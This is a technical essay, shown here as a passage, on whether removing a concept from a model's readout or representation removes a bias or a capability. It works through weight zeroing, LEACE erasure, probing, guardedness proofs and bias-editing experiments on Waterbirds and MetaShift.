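# Does Removing a Named Concept from a Model's Readout Remove the Capability or the Bias?

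## Readouts, representations and five meanings of "removed"

Concept removal means editing a trained machine-learning model so that a named property, such as a person's gender or the background of a photograph, no longer affects what the model does. People attempt it for two reasons. The model's output may depend on a property that ought not to matter, such as gender in a program that ranks job applicants. Or the model may contain knowledge that its developers don't want it to have, such as how to make a weapon. Editing a finished model costs far less than training a new one, and in some models it requires changing only a single number. It is harder to say what the edit achieves, because researchers use "removed" for at least five outcomes, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

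### From photograph to answer

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for training image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They combined bird photographs from one collection with landscapes from another, so that each picture shows a waterbird or a landbird against water or land, which makes four groups. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), a later paper that uses the same data, 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A classifier can therefore do well in training by relying on the background and hardly at all on the bird. This shortcut fails on the test pictures, which show each kind of bird equally often against both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues therefore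 report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever of the four groups the model does worst, alongside the average.

The network turns the pixels of a picture, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called the representation. In the ResNet-50 network that Sagawa and colleagues trained, this list, h, has 2,048 entries. A single entry may not mean anything to a person. The last step, the readout, is much simpler than the earlier ones. It multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds a constant. If the total is above zero, the network classifies the picture as "waterbird".

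Some models have an extra step in between. A concept bottleneck model first computes a score for each of a list of named concepts, and its readout takes in only those scores. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how to build one from an existing network. For each concept they collect pictures that show it and pictures that do not, and fit a flat boundary between the two sets of representations. The direction at right angles to that boundary, c, stands for the concept. A picture's concept score measures how far its representation extends in that direction:

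s = (h · c) / ‖c‖²

Here h · c is the sum of the products of matching entries of h and c, and ‖c‖ is the length of c. The readout is again a weighted sum, this time of concept scores. Training favours weights of exactly zero, so that a person can read the few nonzero weights that remain.

In an example with invented numbers, the model has only two concepts and classifies an image of a warbler, which is a landbird, pasted over a lake. "Webbed feet" scores 0.1 and has a weight of 2. "Water background" scores 0.9 and has a weight of 1.5. The constant is −1, so the total is 0.2 + 1.35 − 1 = 0.55, and the model wrongly answers "waterbird".

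### Zeroing and erasure

Someone who reads the weights can see that the background has a large weight and change it from 1.5 to zero. The total for the warbler then falls to −0.8 and the answer becomes "landbird", which is correct. This operation is zeroing, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues call pruning. It changes one number in the readout and nothing upstream, so the warbler's representation and its score of 0.9 for water stay the same.

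Erasure changes the representation before the readout receives it. The simplest version subtracts the part of h that lies along the concept's direction, leaving h − s·c. Every picture then scores exactly zero for "water background", so the weight of 1.5 can stay because it now multiplies zero. Information about the background may well survive in other directions, though, and better methods account for that. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) presents a method that makes the average representation of the water pictures equal the average for the land pictures, while changing the representations as little as possible.

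### Probes, linear and nonlinear

Nobody can tell by eye whether 2,048 numbers still contain the background, so researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the concept from the representation while the network stays fixed. If the probe does well on new pictures, the information is there. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that this does not show that the network uses that information, because the network played no part in training the probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, add that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use.

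A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the kind of probe. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the entries, as the readout does, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in other ways, such as multiplying them. Suppose that two entries of the representation, a and b, are always +1 or −1. They have the same sign in every water picture and opposite signs in every land picture, and all four combinations are equally common. Both entries then average zero over the water pictures and over the land pictures, so any weighted sum of them has the same average for both backgrounds. Ordinary training drives a linear probe's weights to zero, and the probe makes the same guess for every picture. A probe that can multiply makes no mistakes, because the product ab is +1 for every water picture and −1 for every land picture. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor,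 2026) uses this construction, known as exclusive-or, to separate linear probes from quadratic ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), on the idea that networks store concepts as directions, makes the general point that a linear probe can miss structure that is present.

Researchers disagree about whether they should always use the most powerful probe they can train. A very flexible probe may memorise its training examples or compute the answer itself, in which case its success reflects the probe rather than the representation. One safeguard that Belinkov describes is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. Others reply that the strongest probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. This second view seems better for claims of removal, because the later layers of a network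 are usually nonlinear themselves and anyone who wants to recover the concept can use any probe.

### Five claims

A statement that some edit removed "water background" can mean any of the following.

1. *Zero weight*: the readout gives the concept no weight.
2. *Linear guardedness*: no linear probe predicts the concept from the representation better than a constant guess.
3. *Full guardedness*: no probe of any kind does so.
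4. *Output independence*: the model's outputs no longer depend on the concept.
5. *Resistance to retraining*: modest further training does not bring the concept back.

Anyone with the model's weights can check a claim of zero weight by inspecting them, but the other claims need more care. Linear guardedness is a slightly weaker guarantee than it sounds, because "better" in its definition refers to average loss, the quantity that training a probe minimises, rather than to accuracy. In the example with a and b, the representation is linearly guarded, yet a rule that answers "water" only when a + b exceeds 1 gets three of the four combinations right.

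*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) formulates full guardedness as statistical independence, which means that the representation has the same distribution over water pictures as over land pictures. No finite number of failed probes can establish this. The paper criticizes earlier nonlinear erasure methods for the same reason, since they leave it uncertain whether the concept is gone or only harder to recover. *LEACE* mentions an extreme case in which a representation holds the concept in encrypted form, so that the information is present but no practical probe would find it.

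Output independence has to be a causal claim, because even a perfect bird classifier will answer "waterbird" mostly for pictures of water if 95% of waterbirds appear there, and that correlation is not a fault. The test is to keep the bird, swap the lake for a forest, and see whether the output changes.

Whether a removal resists "modest" retraining depends on how much retraining counts as modest, since enough data will teach almost any network almost anything. A reasonable baseline is a model that never learned the material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on removing capabilities from language models, counts the further training steps an edited model needs to recover the lost knowledge, and compares that with the number needed by a model whose training data never included the material. An edited model that recovers the knowledge much sooner probably retained something that helped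 it relearn. According to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), some researchers attribute such quick recovery to information that stays latent in the network's weights.

### Why the claims do not form a ladder

A claim in this list does not necessarily include the ones before it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to make language models forget, does arrange its subject in cumulative levels. The lowest is suppressed behaviour, followed by weakened representations and then true forgetting, and each level is meant to withstand an attacker with more access to the model than the level below.

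Some parts of the list follow that order, but others don't. Full guardedness includes linear guardedness, because a linear probe is one kind of probe. Resistance to retraining also requires linear guardedness, because fitting a probe is a small amount of further training. If a linear probe can find the background in the representation, a new readout can learn to use it.

Setting a concept's weight to zero is neither necessary nor sufficient to make the output independent of that concept. Suppose the model in the warbler example has a third concept, "ripples", with a score of 0.8 and a weight of 1.2. With the weight of "water background" at zero, the total is still 0.2 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.16, and the answer is still "waterbird". "Ripples" is a proxy, a correlated feature from which the background can partly be inferred. Some concept bottleneck models also have a second path from the representation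 to the output that bypasses the concept scores, and zeroing the weight does not affect that path. Zeroing can even make the output depend more on the background than before. If glare off the water raises the score for some feature of the bird, a negative weight on "water background" may be what cancels the error. Yuksekgonul and colleagues themselves caution that concept weights may not reflect causal effects. Conversely, a simple erasure can leave the weight at 1.5 while the score it multiplies is zero for every picture.

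A model can carry a concept that it never uses. If "webbed feet" and "water background" were the only concepts, and the score for feet did not depend on the scenery, zeroing "water background" in the readout would make the output independent of the scenery, but a linear probe would still find the lake in the representation. This is harmless, but it is less so when a model has stopped showing knowledge that it still carries. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes how a language model put through unlearning, the attempt to make it forget chosen material, can acquire neurons that keep the knowledge from showing without removing it. Ordinary questions may not distinguish this suppression from deletion, because the model's answers look alike in both cases. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) takes its title from the same distinction.

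Full guardedness does not settle the remaining claims either. An erasure step late in a network leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so they still compute the background, and the concept returns if the step is removed or the network learns to bypass it during training. A readout can also depend on the background even when no probe can recover it. Suppose one entry in the representation is +1 when the bird faces left over water or right over land, and −1 otherwise. If birds face each way equally often on both backgrounds, and nothing else in the representation reveals their direction, no probe can recover the background. Yet swapping the background flips the entry in every picture, which changes the answers of a readout that uses it. It would be strange to find such an entry in a trained network, and in ordinary cases full guardedness does protect whatever the model computes from that representation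 alone.

### Bias and capability

The purpose of the removal determines which of the five claims matters. Removing a bias means making the output stop depending on the concept, so the same bird should get the same answer whatever the background. Fairness often has this form, and *LEACE* cites the common requirement that protected attributes such as gender should not causally affect predictions. The claim to test is then output independence, which can hold even if the representation is full of information about lakes, at least as long as nobody replaces the readout.

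Removing a capability means making the model unable to do something even when someone asks for it or retrains the model to do it. For the bird classifier, the capability might be telling a lake from a forest. The evidence that matters is whether the model still lacks the ability after someone tries to retrain it. Output independence is almost no evidence of this, because a bird label was never meant to reveal the background.

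An edit can remove a bias without removing the related capability. Zeroing corrected the two-concept model's mistake about the warbler but left its ability to detect water intact. An edit can also remove the capability and leave the bias, because a bias doesn't require a reliable detector. A faint response to bluish light may be too weak to distinguish a lake from a forest but still change how the model classifies borderline birds.

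Even for capabilities, researchers disagree about how much removal is enough. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of unlearning in language models, separates methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended only to suppress its expression. It suggests that data-protection law may require removal, while suppressing the output may be enough to filter harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues count hazardous knowledge among the threats for which only true forgetting is an adequate defence. Much of the disagreement depends on who has access to the weights. A company that offers a model only through its own interface can perhaps accept a suppressed capability, provided that no prompt elicits it. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, which might restore the capability.

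## What can be proved about zeroed weights and erased directions

A readout built on concept scores is a weighted sum, so arithmetic can show what zeroing a weight does to it. In a simple example, two concept scores, c₁ and c₂, are each +1 in half of the pictures and −1 in the other half. The first score is for the concept to remove and equals z, which is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The second, perhaps for "webbed feet", has a correlation of 0.6 with the first, so the two agree in 80% of pictures. The readout computes 2c₁ + c₂.

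Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In this example it is half the gap between the average score of the water pictures and the average score of the land pictures. The score's covariance with z is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.6. Setting the weight of c₁ to zero leaves a score of c₂, whose covariance with z is 0.6. For a readout with any number of concepts, s = w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ, the formula is

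Cov(s, z) = w₁Cov(c₁, z) + … + wₖCov(cₖ, z)

Zeroing a weight deletes one term from this sum. The covariance then vanishes only if the remaining terms add up to zero, either because no concept with a nonzero weight is correlated with z or because the terms cancel. Zeroing can even increase the covariance. If the weight of c₁ had been −0.6 instead of 2, the covariance would have been zero before zeroing and 0.6 after.

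Zero covariance is weaker than independence, which requires that the remaining concepts together carry no information about z. Output independence requires neither, because it is a causal claim. Zeroing c₁ is enough for output independence if c₂ responds only to webbed feet, despite the remaining covariance, but not if c₂ also responds to glare off the lake. The covariance could be 0.6 in both cases, so we can't tell from the scores alone which one applies.

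### Refitting the readout

Someone who drops a concept may also retrain the readout on the concepts that remain, and this partly undoes the removal. Suppose they fit c₂ by least squares to reproduce the old score. Its new weight is

w₂ + w₁ × Cov(c₁, c₂) / Var(c₂) = 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2

and the covariance with z is 2.2 × 0.6 = 1.32, more than twice what zeroing left. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias: c₂ picks up part of the effect of the missing c₁.

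When c₂ is the only concept left, a larger weight scales the score without changing its sign. The larger weight matters when other concepts also affect the score. We can add a third concept, c₃, which is also ±1, has a weight of 1.5 and is independent of the other two. The model answers "waterbird" when the total score is positive.

| Readout | Score | Covariance with z | "Waterbird" over water | "Waterbird" over land |
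|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2c₁ + c₂ + 1.5c₃ | 2.6 | 90% | 10% |
| Zeroed | c₂ + 1.5c₃ | 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| Refitted | 2.2c₂ + 1.5c₃ | 1.32 | 80% | 20% |

After zeroing, c₃ outweighs c₂ and determines every answer, so the answers are independent of the background, although the score still depends on it. Once the model is refitted, c₂ determines every answer and most of the original disparity returns.

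Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, describes an invented society that pays everyone 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, then subtracts 500 from immigrants' salaries. A regression fitted to ten people without ethnicity predicts 602 plus 128 per year of education. Immigrants in the data have less schooling, so the regression's higher education coefficient captures part of the penalty, and collecting more data would not help. The average gap between natives and immigrants is 760 in the actual salaries and about 333 in this regression's predictions. Žliobaitė recommends fitting the model with ethnicity included and then replacing the ethnicity term with a constant, which reduces the gap to 260 and is the same as zeroing the ethnicity weight, apart from the constant.

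Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, extend the advice to classifiers and prove a theorem that supports it. They define a classifier as latently discriminating if it ranks two members of the same group in the opposite order from the most accurate unrestricted classifier. Refitting does this in the three-concept example. Of two water pictures, the one with c₂ = +1 and c₃ = −1 originally scores 1.5, and the one with c₂ = −1 and c₃ = +1 scores 2.5. Zeroing keeps them in that order, with scores of −0.5 and 0.5, while refitting reverses it, with scores of 0.7 and −0.7. The theorem covers classifiers in which the sensitive feature enters separately from everything else, as in a weighted sum. Among classifiers that ignore the feature and preserve the order within each group, the most accurate one makes the same decisions as the original model with the feature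 held fixed and the threshold adjusted.

This is a good reason to prefer zeroing to refitting, but the standard behind it allows the remaining 0.6. That standard also relies on the original model's ranking within each group, which is sensible only if the training labels were fair within groups.

### Linear guardedness

Zeroing requires a concept that has its own weight. In an ordinary representation of 2,048 numbers, many entries may each carry a trace of the background, and an eraser has to deal with all of them. The usual target is linear guardedness. A representation h linearly guards a concept z if no probe of the form b + w·h predicts z with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, and this must hold for every convex loss function. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is, and it is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average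 of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, are convex, but counting mistakes is not.

Checking this definition directly would mean trying infinitely many probes and losses. *LEACE* proves that it is equivalent to each of the following conditions, which are much easier to check:

- The average representation is the same for every value of the concept.
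- Every entry of the representation has zero covariance with the concept.
- Every linear score computed from the representation has the same average for every value of the concept.

The first two conditions are nearly the same. If the concept is coded as 1 or 0, an entry's covariance with it is the share of pictures that have the concept, multiplied by the difference between the entry's average over those pictures and its average over all pictures. Since the share is not zero, the covariance is zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

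That equal averages make every linear probe useless follows from Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity to averages of any kind. Take any probe and replace each picture's representation by the average for its group, m_z. Within a group the correct answer is always the same, so the replacement simply averages the probe's predictions, and by Jensen's inequality the average loss cannot rise:

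average of L(b + w·h, z) ≥ average of L(b + w·m_z, z)

If both groups have the same average, m, the right-hand side is the loss of the constant guess b + w·m. So for every linear probe there is a constant guess that does at least as well.

The converse can be proved using cross-entropy loss alone. Suppose a probe starts from the best constant guess and is given a very small weight vector along the difference between the two averages. The loss changes at a rate proportional to the size of that difference. If the averages differ at all, a small enough step in the right direction lowers the loss below that of the best constant guess.

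### The LEACE formula

These equivalences also imply that multiplying the representation by a matrix makes it linearly guarded if and only if the matrix sends the vector of covariances between h and z to zero. The simplest erasure, which subtracts the part of h perpendicular to a fitted boundary, may fail this test. In the two-concept example, the boundary with the widest margin between water and land depends only on c₁. Subtracting the part of h perpendicular to it sets c₁ to zero and leaves c₂ unchanged, so the covariance is still 0.6, just as it is after zeroing. Subtracting the part of h along the line that joins the two group averages does pass. *LEACE* points out that several earlier methods therefore already guaranteed linear guardedness, although their inventors had not proved it.

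Many matrices pass the test, including the one that turns every representation into zeros. The LEACE eraser is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. The formula works in three stages:

1. *Whiten.* The matrix W rescales the centred representation so that it varies equally in every direction and its entries are uncorrelated. In the example, c₁ + c₂ has four times the variance of c₁ − c₂, and whitening removes the imbalance.
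2. *Project.* The matrix P keeps only the part that lies along the direction in which the whitened representation covaries with the concept.
3. *Unwhiten.* The matrix W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from h.

In the example, LEACE turns c₁ into 0 and c₂ into c₂ − 0.6c₁, for an average squared change of 1.36. An orthogonal projection that removes the component along the line joining the group averages also gives linear guardedness, but its average squared change is about 1.53. Guardedness determines which direction must be removed but not where the remaining points end up, and LEACE uses the correlations between entries to keep them close to where they were. The same formula is optimal for every measure of squared distance that comes from an inner product, so there is no need to choose one.

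For a concept with two values, LEACE removes a single direction, so a 2,048-dimensional representation keeps 2,047 dimensions. For a concept with k values, it removes at most k − 1 directions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that in practice the averages and covariances are estimated from a sample, so the erased representations are linearly guarded on that sample but not automatically on new pictures.

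### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Even with perfect estimates, the erased example reveals the background. The number c₂ − 0.6c₁ is 0.4 in 80% of water pictures and −1.6 in the other 20%. It is −0.4 in 80% of land pictures and 1.6 in the other 20%. Both groups average zero, as the theorem requires, but each of the four values occurs with only one background, so a probe with a few thresholds can identify the background every time.

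Even without those extra thresholds, an ordinary readout that answers "waterbird" whenever the number is positive gives that answer for 80% of water pictures and 20% of land pictures. A readout that uses c₂ alone, which is what zeroing leaves in the two-concept model, produces the same percentages. LEACE equalises the average score, but for this decision it achieves nothing more than zeroing does. He et al. make a similar point about rankings. In this example, a randomly chosen water picture outranks a randomly chosen land picture in 64% of pairs, whereas with a score that has no information about the background it would do so in 50%.

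In other cases, LEACE has nothing to remove. One example is the exclusive-or pattern, in which x₁ is a fair coin toss, +1 or −1, and x₂ = x₁z. Neither entry covaries with z, so the projection P is zero and LEACE returns the representation unchanged, even though the product x₁x₂ equals z.

Networks also apply nonlinear functions, so the practical question is how much nonlinearity it takes to exploit such a pattern. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, found that choosing among more than two classes can be enough. A log-linear classifier computes a linear total for each class, then converts the totals into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each total and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Earlier work had assumed that if no log-linear classifier could predict gender from a representation, one trained on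 the same representation for another task could not reveal gender either.

Suppose that the other task has four classes, one for each combination of signs of x₁ and x₂. The classifier can give them the weights α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the point (1, 1) the four totals are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the first class receives a probability of about 99.5%, and a larger α brings it arbitrarily close to 1. A second linear classifier can then take the four probabilities as input and output z, by giving positive weights to the first and third classes, where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and negative weights to the other two. A linear probe can get no information about z from the four totals, because a linear function of a linearly guarded representation is also linearly guarded. The leak comes from converting the totals into probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues prove the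 general version for any data that a set of linear boundaries divides into regions, provided that every region contains only one value of the concept.

A more reassuring result holds for yes-or-no linear classifiers, but only under strict conditions. If probes can extract at most a small amount of information about the concept from a representation, the same limit applies to the outputs of any such classifier applied to it. The limit must hold even for probes that report only two levels of confidence, depending on which side of a boundary a picture falls. The number c₂ − 0.6c₁ meets this condition for ordinary linear probes but not for two-level ones, because its sign alone matches the background in 80% of pictures.

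They also prove that if the two groups are equally large and no linear probe beats chance accuracy by more than ε, the rates at which a yes-or-no linear classifier gives each answer differ between the groups by at most 4ε, summed over the two answers. The best linear probe on c₂ − 0.6c₁ beats chance by 0.3, which allows a total difference of 1.2. The "waterbird" readout reaches this limit, with a difference of 0.6 for each answer. Limiting differences in decisions therefore calls for a guarantee about probe accuracy, which LEACE does not provide.

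Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the leak in real representations. They took short biographies labelled with gender and profession, processed them with the language model BERT, and applied an earlier linear eraser. Linear probes for gender then did at most 2% better than always guessing the majority. But when the researchers trained a classifier to reveal gender through its choice among four to eight labels, a second classifier recovered gender almost perfectly from those labels. Ordinary yes-or-no profession classifiers leaked far less. The leak is therefore possible in real data, but a classifier trained for an honest purpose may never produce it. That difference matters a great deal for removing a bias but very little for keeping information from an adversary, who will build the classifier that leaks.

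### Why full independence would be enough

Full guardedness is not vulnerable to stacking, because of a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(h; z) measures, in bits, how much knowing h reduces uncertainty about z, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. For anything computed from h alone, f(h),

I(f(h); z) ≤ I(h; z)

When h is independent of z, water pictures and land pictures produce the same mix of representations. Any fixed procedure applied to those representations therefore produces the same mix of outputs for both, even if it is nonlinear, a hundred layers deep, or designed by someone trying to recover the concept.

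The guarantee holds only when the erased vector is used alone. In the coin example, x₁ and x₂ are each independent of z, but together they determine it. The guarantee therefore no longer applies if a network later combines the erased vector with another, even if that other vector is also independent of the concept by itself. Later layers of a language model combine the representations of many words, so making each word's representation independent of the concept does not ensure that the passage as a whole is independent of it.

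Linear guardedness has no equivalent protection. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a version of mutual information for observers who can only use certain predictors, such as linear ones. It measures how far the best permitted predictor lowers the average cross-entropy loss below that of the best constant guess. If every predictor is permitted, the result is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise the data processing inequality can fail, because computation can make information usable. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as its plain text but is of no use to a reader until it is decrypted. Similarly, x₁ and x₂ give a linear observer zero bits about z, but their product gives it one bit.

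*LEACE* extends the data processing argument to causation by treating causal dependence as a special kind of statistical dependence. On this view, an output that carries no information about a concept cannot causally depend on it. This is nearly always right, but it fails when effects cancel exactly, as in the entry that combined the background with the direction the bird faces.

### Whether full independence is achievable

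Replacing a representation with random noise makes it independent of a concept but also destroys the rest of its information. *LEACE* conjectures that no tractable method can keep that information while hiding the concept from every nonlinear adversary, unless one knows in detail how the data arise. The paper argues for this conjecture but does not prove it. Erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case, where the concept is encrypted, extracting it is intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions. If a known algorithm produced the data, one might be able to cut the links in it that connect the concept to the representation.

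In the worst case, the concept is encrypted in a way that defeats the eraser, but the same encryption also defeats an adversary who has no key. The problem becomes serious if the adversary has the key or if the network's later layers contain it. Even if trained networks encrypt nothing, an eraser can only remove dependence it can find.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives what erasure can achieve when the distribution is known. It assumes a finite set of possible representations, each of which occurs with only one value of the concept. The erased representation can then be fully independent of the concept whenever there are more representations than concept values. It can retain at most H(X|A) bits of information about the original, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about the original representation X that remains once the concept A is known. Under these assumptions,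 the unavoidable loss equals the information in the concept itself, which is one bit for an evenly split yes-or-no concept.

An eraser can reach this limit if the two groups have the same list of probabilities, perhaps in a different order. It pairs each representation in one group with an equally likely one in the other and gives both the same new value. In the two-concept example, the water group has c₂ = +1 with probability 0.8 and c₂ = −1 with probability 0.2, and the land group has the reverse. The eraser matches c₂ = +1 over water with c₂ = −1 over land, and so keeps only the product c₁c₂, which records whether the two concepts agree. This product is +1 in 80% of pictures on either background, so it is independent of z. It retains about 0.72 of the original 1.72 bits, the most that any full erasure can.

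The product is also independent of c₂. If c₂ was webbed feet, the eraser has kept as many bits as possible but lost the one fact that a bird classifier needed. An eraser that adds randomness can preserve some information about c₂, but even the best one yields a value that matches c₂ in only 70% of pictures. This loss comes from the correlation between the two concepts, and no erasure method can avoid it.

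When the groups' probabilities don't match, full independence is still possible, but the limit can't be reached. The eraser must then send some representations to new values at random, and finding the assignment that preserves the most information involves an NP-hard problem, for which no efficient exact method is known. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses an approximation that comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum for a given pair of distributions, and its search for a common target distribution may not find the best one. The guarantee holds for a known distribution, but the distributions of real representations must be estimated from samples, so these results don't contradict the conjecture.

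Simai and colleagues avoid estimating the distribution explicitly by training an encoder to produce an erased representation and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation and the concept's value. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the concept, it keeps as much information as any representation independent of the concept could. The proof assumes that everything else in the original is independent of the concept, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach this ideal result.

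How close trained erasers come to full erasure has to be measured experimentally. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the problem largely open. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tracks how much useful information is lost as an eraser removes more of the nonlinear dependence on the concept.

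## Experiments that set a concept's weight to zero

Setting one concept's weight to zero leaves in place whatever the other concepts carry. To measure how much that is in a trained model, researchers train a classifier on pictures in which a background or a companion object nearly always goes with the label. They then zero the weight of that background or object and test the classifier on pictures that break the link. The results vary widely. In one experiment, the edit achieved almost half as much as further training on the new kind of picture. In another, it nearly halved accuracy in the worst group.

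### Building and editing the bottleneck

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the post-hoc concept bottleneck that several of these experiments edit. It turns an existing network's representation into scores for named concepts and feeds them to a linear readout with few nonzero weights. They need only 50 pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without, to find each concept's direction in the representation, and the pictures need not come from the network's training data. When a concept has no labelled pictures, they use CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations. For example, they use CLIP's representation of the word "stripes" to represent the concept of stripes.

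The bottleneck often lowers accuracy somewhat. On one dataset of skin lesions, a bottleneck with eight concepts did nearly as well as the full network, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, accuracy fell from 0.701 to 0.520. A hybrid version adds a residual path, a second linear readout that takes in the whole representation and learns to correct the concept readout's errors. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 0.680, recovering most of the loss.

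The editor looks through the concepts with the largest positive weights for a class and zeroes the weights of those that don't belong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried rescaling the remaining positive weights to restore the original total. Suppose the class "table" has weights of 3 for "dog", 1.5 for "legs" and 0.5 for "wood". Zeroing "dog" removes 3 of the total 5, so rescaling multiplies the other two by 2.5, to 3.75 and 1.25. Without rescaling, "table" would tend to score lower than classes whose weights weren't edited.

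### Ten shifted datasets and thirty users

For the test they used MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by what else appears in them. In one of ten scenarios, every training picture of a table also contains a dog and no test picture of a table does. The researchers knew which concept was at fault and zeroed its weight for the affected class. They also fine-tuned the model on pictures of the test kind, as a measure of how much an edit could hope to gain. Average accuracy over the ten scenarios was:

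| Model | Unedited | Zeroed | Zeroed and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| With residual path | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

Zeroing alone gained about 0.03, and rescaling tripled that. The test pictures of tables contain no dogs, so zeroing the "dog" weight affects their totals only because a picture without a dog still gets some score for "dog", perhaps a negative one. The larger problem was that the model had put too little weight on the features of tables. Rescaling raises that weight, but it also raises the total for "table" in any picture with legs and wood, so the model may label some chairs as tables.

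The best edit gained less with the residual path (0.058) than without it (0.093). Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute this to information about the dog that remains in the residual path. Their second experiment does not support this explanation, though one would expect it from the model's design.

In that experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers edited models for nine scenarios without knowing which concept was at fault. For each model, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, but they did not see accuracy until they had finished. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 0.620 to 0.719, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 0.604. The gain therefore depended on which concepts were removed, and people could choose them well without data. An algorithm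 that chose concepts by checking the test images reached 0.740, only slightly higher than the participants.

The users gained almost as much with the residual path (0.094) as without it (0.099). If leftover information had held back the hybrid model in the first experiment, it should have done so here too. But unlike the first experiment, this one used a CLIP network and concepts defined by words, and the users removed several related concepts instead of one. A richer list of concepts may have left the residual path with less to correct. Neither experiment measured what the residual path carries, which would require adding a dog to a picture and removing it again while the "dog" weight stays at zero.

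### When removal made the worst group worse

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, repeated the exercise with six computer science students and two kinds of model, the post-hoc bottleneck with CLIP concepts and PIP-Net. The post-hoc bottleneck used roughly 10 to 30 concepts. PIP-Net learns its own concepts, usually 100 to 200, each a recurring kind of image patch that it shows to the user as a set of examples. The students marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task, mostly backgrounds. The tasks were Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift in which the model tells cats from dogs and the misleading feature is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs.

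| Treatment | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Concepts removed | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Removed, then retrained | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| Removed, then reweighted | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
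| Reweighted and augmented | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

On both tasks, removal helped PIP-Net a little and harmed the post-hoc bottleneck. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that a model with so few concepts had relied on the background and ignored the bird, so removing the background left it little information to base its predictions on.

That is probably part of the explanation, but their other results suggest a second cause. When they had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, choose the concepts to remove, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 2.5%. On CelebA, where the model had to tell blond hair from dark in celebrity portraits, average accuracy over all groups fell from 76.2% to 19.9%. A model that had only lost information about hair should be right about half the time. To be wrong four times in five, it must have shifted towards the wrong answer. That can happen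 when one side of the comparison loses a large weight and nothing compensates for it. Žliobaitė advised replacing the sensitive term with a constant, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues rescaled for a similar reason, but the removal step here did neither. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a misplaced threshold, which a new constant could correct, though no experiment has separated the two causes.

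The effect of "removing the background" depended on who removed it, and the standard deviation of 15.8 is larger than the drop it accompanies. Pairs of students edited copies of the same model, and on Waterbirds their average agreement was 97.9% for PIP-Net's patches but only 51.4% for the post-hoc model's verbal concepts.

### Retraining on biased and reweighted pictures

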